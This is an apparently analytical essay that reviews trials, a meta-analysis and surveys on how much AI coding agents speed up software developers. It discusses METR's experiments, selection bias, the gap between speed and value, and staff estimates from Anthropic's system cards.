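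In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well users understand a program after building it with AI help. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to one of two tools, both based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe for the web. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own program without looking at it. Finally, both groups used the chatbot to add features such as a reset button.

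Students with the agent finished the first task faster and met more of its requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a large gap by the usual conventions. They were hardly more accurate at extending the program. Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that roughly cancel out. The agent gave its users better code to start from, but they understood it less. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. That comparison needs some caution because the agent affected the quality of the first program, so the groups being compared no longer differ only by chance.

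How students used the agent may also matter. Those who approved its changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 62% for those who accepted changes by just sending the next prompt. But only seven students approved changes file by file, and they already knew more about web programming than the others. The students had not been told that questions would follow, so they had less reason to study the code than a developer who expects to maintain a program for years.

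*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people who used a chat assistant also remembered their code less well. The 29 participants with the assistant scored 89% on a coding assessment, while the 26 without AI scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the first group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the second. But one developer's weak grasp of the code need not make it harder for others to work on. Borg and colleagues asked developers to extend, without AI, programs that others had written with or without it, and found no clear difference in the speed or quality of their work between the two kinds of program. They ran that experiment in late 2024, before agents were common.

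Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four engineers who program industrial robots at a German company and found that a coding agent did not help them work faster or better, except when they had to generate highly repetitive movement routines. The engineers did six types of task with and without Claude Code on two days eight weeks apart. Because customers' code was confidential, the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a model the company could host on a single processor of its own.

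The engineers' results with the agent improved on the second day, especially in following the company's programming standards. They had more experience by then, but Fares and Herbold had also changed the agent so that it automatically received the manual for the robots' programming language. Four people are too few to separate these two causes. Still, the study shows that a company's results on its first day with an agent can be a poor guide to its later results.

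### How far the differences explain the results

| Trial | Tool | Task | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | One small program from scratch | 95 freelancers | 55.8% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Ordinary company work | 4,867 developers | 26% more pull requests |
| Becker and colleagues | Mostly Cursor, with chat and an agent | Tasks from their own projects | 16 experienced developers | 19% more time |
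| Chen and colleagues | Agent, compared with Copilot | Set problems | 20 students | 60% correct instead of 25% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent, compared with a restricted chatbot | One small browser game | 54 students | Better first program, poorer understanding |
| Fares and Herbold | Agent with a self-hosted model | Typical robotics tasks | 4 engineers | No gain except on repetitive code |

Chance alone probably does not explain the conflict between the results of Cui and colleagues and those of the METR trial. Converted into output per hour, METR's interval runs from a 28% loss to a 2% loss, while the interval for the three companies runs from a 6% gain to a 46% gain. Better AI cannot explain the companies' better result either, because they used the older and weaker tool.

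Differences between the participants explain part of the conflict. Senior developers at Microsoft showed no clear gain, and METR's participants knew the code they worked on even better. But experience doesn't explain all of it, since Google's senior developers gained more than its juniors. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett (2026) tests the role of expertise directly by measuring six kinds of it among developers in India before giving them different levels of access to AI. The choice of outcome also matters. Copilot may have inflated the number of pull requests by leading people to submit smaller ones, whereas METR's developers had fixed their list of tasks in advance.

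*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomized. The pooled effect was a Hedges' g of 0.33. Hedges' g is roughly the difference between the average results with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation of individual results. If tasks take an hour on average with a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a g of 0.33 corresponds to a saving of about ten minutes.

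The average effect differed greatly by setting. It was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting accounted for about 36% of the variation between studies. Laboratory tasks are typically shorter and more structured, and require less familiarisation with existing code, but with only three company studies and four open-source ones, Maier and colleagues cannot say which of these differences matters most.

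Their pooled estimate did not grow as newer studies came in, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. That conclusion is premature for agents, because the studies end in 2025 and most tested earlier kinds of tool. None of the six trials in the table tested experienced developers using a leading 2026 agent on their own projects.

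## Why a trial can miss gains from agents

METR's second trial came closer to that than any of the six. It began in August 2025, when Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers, and followed the same procedure as the early-2025 trial. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were unreliable and probably understated how much AI helped.

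### The late-2025 trial

The trial covered 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of them had taken part in the earlier trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150 in the earlier trial.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
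|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late-2025 trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late-2025 trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A developer who takes 18% less time per task can finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours, and one who takes 4% less time can finish about 4% more. Both later intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't establish that AI helped either group.

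The 19% slowdown was measured across all 16 original participants, and the ten who returned chose to do so, so their apparent change from a clear slowdown to a clear gain may partly reflect who came back. The new recruits saved less time than the returning developers even though they had more small, new projects, where many people expect AI to help most. The intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

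METR thinks the true saving is probably at least as large as the estimates. It also believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The case that the trial missed gains depends on claims about who took part, which tasks they submitted and how they worked, and some are much better supported than others.

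### Developers and tasks that stay out

Developers who expect agents to save them a lot of time have the most reason to avoid a trial that forbids agents for half their tasks. METR found that a growing share of developers didn't want to work under that rule, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One participant from the early-2025 trial wanted to help the research but was torn about coming back, saying "I really like using AI!" If the developers who gain most stay away, the trial measures the effect only on those who gain less.

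However, some developers who now refuse to work without AI may be misjudging whether it helps them, as developers in the early-2025 trial did. METR attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI but says the pay cut probably contributed. Losing developers over pay biases the result only if they would have gained more or less from AI than those who took part.

Developers who join the trial can also keep some of their work out of it, as 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed did. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. The problem isn't entirely new. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, by a participant in the early-2025 trial, also points to selection effects.

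An example with invented figures shows how this distorts the result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40:

- **All 100 tasks.** With AI, the 60 take 54 hours and the 40 take 12. That makes 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%.
- **The tasks she submits.** She withholds half of the tasks where AI saves 70%, so the trial receives 80. They take 80 hours by hand and 60 with AI (54 + 6), a saving of 25%.

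The trial's estimate in this example is wrong even though random assignment works perfectly, because the coin flip applies only to the tasks she submits. The error is larger if the tasks she withholds are long. If AI cuts one of them from 20 hours to 2, it saves 18 hours, three times as much as it saves on all 60 of the less suitable tasks together.

This reasoning assumes that developers know in advance which tasks suit AI, and their record in the early-2025 trial gives reason to doubt that. If their forecasts were worthless, the tasks they withheld would be roughly random, and the trial would find about the right average. The survey result also doesn't show how much work was withheld, because it counts developers who withheld some tasks, which could mean one task each or most of their work.

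Other tasks dropped out after the coin flip, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One developer finished none of those tasks. An abandoned task has no completion time, so the comparison omits it. If developers abandon the tasks that prove most tedious without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Comparing tasks with similar forecasts, as in the early-2025 trial, removes part of this bias, but it can't correct for tasks that turned out harder than the developer expected.

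Unfinished tasks probably mattered less than the withheld ones. METR judged them a less severe problem, and in the early-2025 trial, developers who finished all their tasks slowed down about as much as the whole group. This is only somewhat reassuring, because developers have presumably become more tempted to abandon manual work since then.

### Timing several agents at once

When developers run several agents at once, time per task can give the wrong answer even if every figure in the log is accurate.

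Suppose a developer has three tasks that take 90 minutes each by hand, or 270 minutes if she does them one after another. Now suppose three agents work on them side by side, and she finishes all three in 120 minutes, including her reviews. Each task took 120 minutes from start to finish instead of 90, so time per task looks 33% worse, but her output per hour is 2.25 times as high.

The result therefore depends on how she logs her time, and she could defend either of two methods. If she enters 120 minutes for every task, she records six hours of work in a two-hour session. If she divides the session equally, she enters 40 minutes per task, and AI appears to have cut the time by 56%.

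Assigning AI task by task may also prevent the developer from working this way. If two of her three tasks are randomly assigned to be done without AI, she has only one to give to an agent. She could do one of the others by hand while the agent runs, but she would have to stop to answer its questions. Those interruptions slow the manual work and make AI look better by comparison, so parallel work can also bias the trial in favor of AI.

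The figure of 2.25 is also a high estimate. It requires three independent tasks that are ready to start, each taking no more than 40 minutes of the developer's attention. If each task takes her an hour to specify and review, she needs at least 180 minutes for all three, and her output is at most 1.5 times as high. Many developers, including many Codex users, don't work on tasks in parallel. METR considers its timings unreliable for the developers who did, but the other developers' timings are still usable.

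### Different work and different skills

With agents, developers may do different work or do the same work more thoroughly. Some participants told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, chosen to suit AI's strengths. Others said that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation or tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. If a developer takes an hour to fix a bug by hand without writing a test, and an hour with an agent to fix it and write a good test, a trial that measures only time will find no gain.

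Developers wrote more code with AI in the early-2025 trial, which may be a sign of such a difference. But METR researcher Kwa (2026) warns that AI may use more code to provide the same functionality.

Kwa also describes colleagues generating things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If a developer accepts worse code from an agent than she would have written herself, a trial that measures only time overstates the gain. Agents do change the work, but that is not a good reason to think the trial errs in one particular direction.

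Another argument is that trials end before people have learned to use the tools. The early-2025 data only weakly supported this, and it is even less convincing for the later trial, where some participants already found it painful to work without AI.

Gains don't always increase with time. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite several studies of ordinary work in which a large initial increase faded after a few months, so a short trial could just as well measure a temporary peak. Company records that follow the same developers for longer are better for testing whether gains grow with use.

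Experience with agents can also make developers worse at working without them. One participant compared going back to working without agents to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers have become slower without AI, a trial correctly measures how much speed they would lose if they stopped using it now, but exaggerates how much faster they are than before they started.

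### How large could the error be?

The arguments about missing developers and missing tasks give the best reason to expect an underestimate, but they don't establish its size. If AI saved 15% instead of 70% on the 40 more suitable tasks in the 100-task example, the true saving would be 12%. A developer who withheld half of those 40 tasks would reduce the measured saving only to about 11%. METR says selection seems to affect a minority of developers and a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing developers are probably the most active users of AI.

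In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to check whether AI's effect varied in the way the selection argument requires. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by 6%. The estimated saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will help, so the tasks they withheld were probably better suited to it. But the difference is only seven percentage points, much smaller than the gap between 10% and 70% in the invented example.

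TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer. The largest was a 25% time saving, so even the developer who apparently gained most was well short of working twice as fast. A rough simulation then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing from the sample. It gave the missing tasks an extra saving equal to the difference between the two types of task, and assumed the missing developers were all as good with AI as the best one in the sample. The overall saving came to about 20%.

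TFD describes this as neither a correction nor a best guess, and that caveat is justified. The one-hour threshold came out of some experimentation that favoured larger differences, and the analysis gives no confidence intervals. Assuming that half of the tasks are missing is also generous, because the survey counted developers, not tasks. But the simulation relies on people and tasks that stayed in the trial, so it can't represent a job that goes from 20 hours to 2 if developers kept every such job out.

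One can avoid guessing what the missing work looked like by asking how much AI would have to save on it. Suppose that 30% of developers stayed away, and that those who took part withheld 30% of their tasks. Both are minorities, as METR describes, but together they remove 51% of the work, because the trial observes only 70% of 70%. If AI saved 6% on the work in the trial, the missing 51% must make up the difference between that and any larger overall figure:

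missing work's saving = (overall saving − 0.49 × 6%) ÷ 0.51

| If the true saving across all work was | AI must have saved this much on the missing work |
|---|---|
| 15% | 24% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 35% | 63% |
| 50% | 92% |

A true saving of 25% is quite possible on these assumptions, but a saving of 50%, which would mean that developers worked twice as fast, is implausible. Nearly all of the missing work would have to resemble the most extreme case that a participant described, the 20-hour task that AI finishes in 2 hours.

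The calculation is crude because it treats all tasks as equally long and takes the 6% at face value, although the true figure for the sample could be several points higher or lower. It also ignores the timing problem, which could hide a large gain for people who ran several agents. But it shows that correcting for selection could much more easily turn a small measured effect into a moderate one than into a huge one. The calculation applies only to the tools of late 2025 and early 2026. The forum post *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reports a growing feeling that developers with more recent models are at least 50% faster, and the late-2025 data can neither confirm nor refute that.

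### Designs that might do better

According to the same post, nobody is likely to repeat METR's measurements now that AI is so common. METR plans to rely partly on evidence that doesn't need a control group, such as questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of what agents can do alone. It has also proposed several ways to keep random assignment.

The simplest remedy is to pay developers more and run shorter, more intensive experiments, so that they put up with the rules. Higher pay should bring back developers who left over money and some of those who dislike coding by hand. Neither change solves the problem of timing tasks done in parallel, and a shorter experiment gives people less time to practise. It also favours tasks that fit into a few days, which excludes much of the work on a large project.

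#### Assigning whole people

Researchers could instead assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, and those assigned to use AI could run as many agents as they liked, because researchers would compare total output over several weeks. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, because a developer who dislikes giving up AI for half her tasks is unlikely to agree to give it up for all of them.

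A trial that assigns access by developer also needs far more participants, because chance can easily put more of the productive developers in one group. When METR assigns individual tasks, it mostly compares each developer with herself. Cui and colleagues assigned access by developer, and their estimate was imprecise even with thousands of participants.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that avoided most refusals by recruiting only people who hadn't adopted coding agents, so nobody had to give up a tool they depended on. Starting in March 2026, the company gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of free access to Claude Code and compared them with a control group for six months. The group with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

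This solution excludes the keenest users by design. Anthropic followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents and found that they produced more than the others, but because they had chosen to use agents, the comparison can't show that agents were the reason. The control group could also still use AI. To clean data, 34% of those given free access used AI, but so did 25% of the control group, so for most people the access didn't change whether they used AI for that task. This kind of trial will become harder to run as more people adopt agents. Among the quantitative social scientists surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October.

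#### Giving everyone the same tasks

If researchers choose the tasks, developers can't withhold the ones that suit AI. But *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more done in their actual work. Such tasks also exclude any benefit from choosing different work, and participants usually lack an experienced maintainer's knowledge of the code.

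Fixed tasks make it possible to run a trial in which everybody has AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Only active human time counted towards the eight hours, so time spent waiting for an agent was excluded.

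Even keen users have little reason to refuse a trial that compares one model with another, but such a trial doesn't measure how much either model improves on working by hand. Researchers could test each new model against its predecessor and multiply the ratios, but the errors would compound, and they would still have to compare the oldest model with no AI. The pilot also used a single task with an easily measured result, so the figure of 1.8 may not hold for other work.

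Another forum post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests timing only people who have AI and comparing their times with estimates of how long the tasks would take by hand. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000, or more if several engineers attempted each task. That is cheap, but any error in the estimates carries over to the calculated speed-up. If experts estimate that a small JavaScript interpreter takes 80 hours to write by hand and it really takes 40, the calculated speed-up is twice the true one.

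### The Stanford experiment in India

The largest recent attempt to solve these problems took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT services company. Bennett and other researchers at Stanford randomly assigned 6,806 employees to one of three levels of AI access, expecting about 5,000 to attend:

- **No AI:** 849 people.
- **Weaker AI:** 2,977 people, who had GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, a small model.
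- **Stronger AI:** 2,980 people, who had Copilot with Haiku and the larger Claude models Sonnet and Opus.

Everyone received the same 14 programming tasks, divided into two blocks of three and a half hours. The tasks involved adding features to a document-management program whose code had never been online, so it was new to both the participants and the models. Hidden tests determined how many points participants earned, and a task with no submission counted as zero.

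This design removes several of the problems in METR's trial. Participants couldn't choose their tasks, and unfinished tasks stayed in the results. The score measures what people completed in a fixed period, so it fully counts work done on several tasks at once. The company withdrew employees' usual AI tools without notice, and employees learned whether they would have AI only when they logged in, so nobody could stay at home to avoid the group without it.

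The surprise may have created a different bias. Someone who depends on AI and suddenly loses it might work badly that day or give up in annoyance, which would exaggerate the benefit of having it. The results for employees who don't normally write code also depend on an assumption. Bennett considered it unfair to give them programming tasks without help, so all of them were assigned to the AI groups and their performance without AI will be treated as zero. That may be close to the truth, but it wasn't measured.

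A more serious limitation is how the researchers chose the tasks. They began with 20 candidates and removed any that the strongest available model solved on its first attempt from the written assignment. This excluded the tasks on which AI might save the most time. The choice makes sense if the aim is to learn which human skills matter when people work with AI, since a person has little to contribute to a task that the model can solve alone.

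Suppose, with invented figures, that the researchers removed six of the 20 tasks for this reason. Without AI, people earn 40% of the points on every task. With AI, they earn 100% on those six and 60% on the other 14. Across all 20 tasks, AI raises the average score from 40% to 72%, a gain of 32 percentage points. On the remaining 14, the gain is only 20 points. The researchers have excluded tasks where AI helps most, as METR's participants did by withholding tasks, although the researchers did so openly and for a good reason.

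Other features favour AI. The program was unfamiliar to everyone, so no participant had the knowledge that may have let METR's experienced developers match the tools in early 2025. The automatic tests don't measure how easy the code is to maintain. To make one of the two blocks more realistic, Bennett presented its requirements as interviews with a non-programmer colleague, and participants had to work out the exact rules themselves. The researchers predict that AI will help less in that block.

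The trial's registration lists no results. A small difference between the groups wouldn't show that agents help little in ordinary work, which also includes the easy tasks that the researchers removed. A large difference would be more informative, since AI would have produced it on tasks that the best model couldn't solve at the first attempt.

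## What developers report, and why speed is not value

The trials timed tasks, counted pull requests or scored solutions, but none measured the value of the extra work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about AI's effect on their speed and, separately, on the value of what they produced. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answer for value was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on how METR worded the question.

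### METR's survey

The largest groups were academics and PhD students (129), software engineers (87), researchers (71) and founders or managers (48). Respondents had 12 years of programming experience on average but only seven months with agents, and half regularly used Claude Code.

The speed question was about how much longer people's work would take without AI. An answer of 3x means that someone who works 40 hours a week would have needed 120 hours to do the same things by hand. METR asked about value in three ways:

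- **Time.** How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- **Copies.** How many people with your skills but no AI would your team need to hire to replace you?
- **Share.** What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

Someone who says a month's work would have taken two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it. METR intended the time and share questions to match like this, but the answers differed noticeably. It also found no clear sign that the copies question produced higher numbers, although it had expected this because several people lose time coordinating. The answers were moderately correlated, so people weren't replying at random, but many probably had no precise figure in mind.

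Asked in the same wording about all three dates, respondents put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The increase is consistent with improvement in the tools, but respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. It also refers to the period of METR's first trial, when developers felt faster with AI but were slower.

METR used a convenience sample, recruited mostly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants were paid, averaging $200, which may have attracted some people with no strong opinion about AI. Even so, the response rate was too low to treat the medians as typical of developers in general.

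METR's own employees reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may be more accurate because they know how badly developers misjudged AI's effect in the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected for that error. Their work may also suit AI less, or they may have less freedom to switch to work that suits it more. METR weakly favours the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right.

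### The dashboard that nobody would have built

Suppose project A takes a developer a 40-hour week and is worth 100 to her company. With AI, she finishes it in 32 hours and uses the other eight to build a dashboard worth 10, which would have taken 40 hours without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 40 hours, worth 100 | 32 hours, worth 100 |
| Dashboard | Not built | 8 hours, worth 10 |
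| Total | 40 hours, worth 100 | 40 hours, worth 110 |

She can give three correct answers when somebody asks how much AI helped:

- **Speed on the work she did: 2x.** A and the dashboard would have taken 80 hours by hand, and she did both in 40.
- **Speed on her original work: 1.25x.** A took 32 hours instead of 40.
- **Value: 1.1x.** Her week's work was worth 110 instead of 100.

If she answers 2x, she hasn't misremembered anything. The mistake would be to conclude that her company now gets twice as much from her.

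METR's *Task substitution and uplift* (2026) explains the difference by treating the hours a task takes as its price. Statisticians face a similar problem with inflation, because people buy different things when prices change. They can compare the cost of last year's shopping at last year's and this year's prices, or do the same for this year's shopping, and the results differ. METR likewise distinguishes old tasks, which a person chooses at pre-AI prices, from new tasks, which she chooses at post-AI prices. Under simplifying assumptions, the three gains have a fixed order:

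speed gain on old tasks ≤ value gain ≤ speed gain on new tasks

The speed gain on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out the benefit of moving to work that AI has made quick to do. Measuring the gain on new tasks gives the highest figure, since it counts as time saved the hours that nobody would have spent doing the work by hand.

METR gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, taking an hour for each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, and she now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. Her old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 1.33x. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 1.5x. The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests can make up for documents she doesn't write.

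Cunningham (2025) gives a formula for this:

value gain = ((1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1))^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Here s is the share of time she originally spent on tasks that AI speeds up, β is how much faster AI makes them, and ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. In METR's example, s is 0.5 and β is 2.

| How easily pull requests replace documents | ε | Value gain |
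|---|---|---|
| Not at all, because each feature needs its manual | 0 | 1.33x |
| Moderately | close to 1 | 1.41x |
| Fairly easily | 2 | 1.50x |
| Almost perfectly | very large | close to 2x |

The three measures differ more when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. For a pull request that used to take five hours and now takes one, METR calculates a gain of 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks, assuming moderate substitution. A median speed gain of 3x is therefore consistent with a value gain of up to 2x.

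The dashboard example violates METR's inequality, because the value gain of 1.1x is below the 1.25x gain on old tasks. The inequality assumes that the developer uses her time as well as she can and that 25% more work is worth 25% more. If she had spent the eight spare hours on work as valuable as A, her week would have been worth 125. She may have had no such work available, or she may have built the dashboard because it was fun. METR warns that people choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and that they sometimes use AI to learn. The gain on old tasks is therefore a sensible minimum for the value gain of a team with a long list of equally useful work, but not for everyone.

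METR calls a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. The apps took him minutes instead of months but added only modest value. He had built almost none before, which they take as evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they had previously required. They suggest that such tasks partly explain why workers feel 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

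Their argument sets an upper limit on the value of new tasks, but the true value could be anywhere below it. The developer's choice of project A over the dashboard shows only that 40 hours of manual work on the dashboard would have been worth less than 100. If it was worth 90, her value gain was 1.9x instead of 1.1x. Judging which figure is closer requires knowing what the dashboard is for.

A few such tasks can dominate a speed estimate. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. METR expected more answers like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

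The same distinction complicates METR's own trials. Participants listed their tasks knowing that they would have AI for only some of them, so the lists were probably somewhere between what they would have chosen with AI and without it. The measured change in time is therefore not a clean estimate for either old or new tasks.

### Why self-reports may be too high

Speed estimates may be high because people include Cadillac tasks, but people can also be wrong about their own work. To estimate a gain, a developer must imagine a month without AI, and the more she uses agents, the longer ago her last such month was. METR tested its answers where it could, starting with the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions:

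- METR could see public results of the work in two cases and is confident that both people exaggerated.
- In two others, it was suspicious because the descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do.
- One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspects that the gain was in quantity more than value.
- The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

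These were the most extreme answers, so they don't show that the median is wrong. METR considers a median of up to 2x plausible but suspects that people would give lower figures if they thought for longer. It also removed ten of the 359 respondents for contradictory or impossible answers, which made little difference to most of the results. But checking for consistency can't catch an error that affects every answer, and someone who overrates AI's effect on one question will probably overrate it on the next.

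METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median respondent said 29% of a month's salary. This suggests that people find the tools useful, but the figure is uncertain because METR had to rely on Claude's estimates of respondents' salaries, and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage. It also may not reflect the tools' value to employers, since employees aren't the main beneficiaries of their extra output. A developer might pay to avoid tedious work even if her company gained nothing, or refuse to pay for a tool that doubled her value to the company.

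Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments. Timing may explain part of the difference, since METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys in 2025 or later, when AI could do much more. The early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that collected both survey and experimental data from the same people.

### What AI companies' staff say

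Developers can also say whether they would have done a task without AI, which company records such as Git history don't show. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so about 16% of all their work would not otherwise have been done. Examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and experiments that would have cost too much to run by hand.

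The survey also found drawbacks that a count of merged changes would not capture. Staff generally reported spending a little less time on each kind of task and producing considerably more. But some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code. More than half of respondents believed they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work.

On average, respondents said that Claude made them 50% more productive, up from 20% a year earlier. Anthropic sells Claude, so it had a clear interest in this result. The answers weren't anonymous, and about half came from people who responded to posts on internal Slack channels, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented. Anthropic acknowledges both problems. It also reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose 67% when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, but pull requests can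 increase without an equal increase in value.

Anthropic has also published staff estimates of productivity gains in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. A comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.6, for which 16 people estimated gains of between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic reports an average gain of about 4x compared with no AI. This average is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

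Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what the question was. "Four times as productive" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful to the company as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the figure in this second, much stronger sense is about 1.55x.

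Anthropic doesn't treat the 4x as a measure of its overall progress either. It estimates that AI research at the company has sped up less than twofold, because testing promising ideas still takes large amounts of computing. When it followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

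For the same card, 18 staff members judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four others gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model. Similar discussions might also lower the 4x estimate.

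A high productivity figure helps Anthropic sell Claude, but its safety policy sets a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research, so the company also has a reason to conclude that overall progress has not doubled. Its later system cards give outsiders little to check. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes a "meaningful acceleration" concentrated in engineering and withholds some internal measures for competitive reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarises the models' effect on the pace of its research as "in line with current trends".

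### Trust and time savings among other developers

Surveys of more ordinary developers show wide use of AI and limited trust in it. The latest large one is Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, run by the question-and-answer site for programmers. It received 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 answered the question about trust:

| Trust in AI output at work | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
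| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's claim of a huge increase in trust in AI, from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, is doubtful because it compares answers to different questions. The 2025 results covered by Tech Brew (2025) concerned trust in AI's accuracy, which 46% of developers doubted. The 2026 figure includes everyone who trusts AI in at least some circumstances. Somebody who relies on AI only for low-risk tasks counts towards the 87% but might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted its accuracy. The share of developers with a favourable attitude to AI tools rose much less, from 60% to 62%.

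Concern about agents seems to be easing. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on a smaller survey in May, found that 47% strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents, down from 57% a year earlier. The way developers use AI is also consistent with the answers about verification. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

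In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 69% of developers who used agents felt more productive, but only 17% saw better collaboration in their teams, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Few developers used agents every day at that time. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because anyone can take part and Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

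Estimates of hours saved have been less stable. Atlassian, which sells project management software, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers for *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* (2025), and 68% of the developers reported saving more than ten hours a week with AI. A year later, only 26% reported saving that much, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Agents improved enormously over that year, so the true savings probably didn't fall so steeply. Atlassian may have reached different people or asked the question differently, and developers may have forgotten how long manual work takes. They may also be spending more time correcting AI's output.

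These answers are difficult to reconcile with METR's. A developer who saves ten hours in a 40-hour week does work that would take 50 hours without AI, a speed gain of 1.25x. METR's median respondent claimed 3x, equivalent to saving 80 hours a week. The two surveys' results also differ on the direction of change, since METR's respondents thought AI's contribution had grown over the past year. Different samples and wording could explain much of this, but either figure would be a poor basis for a company's staffing plan.

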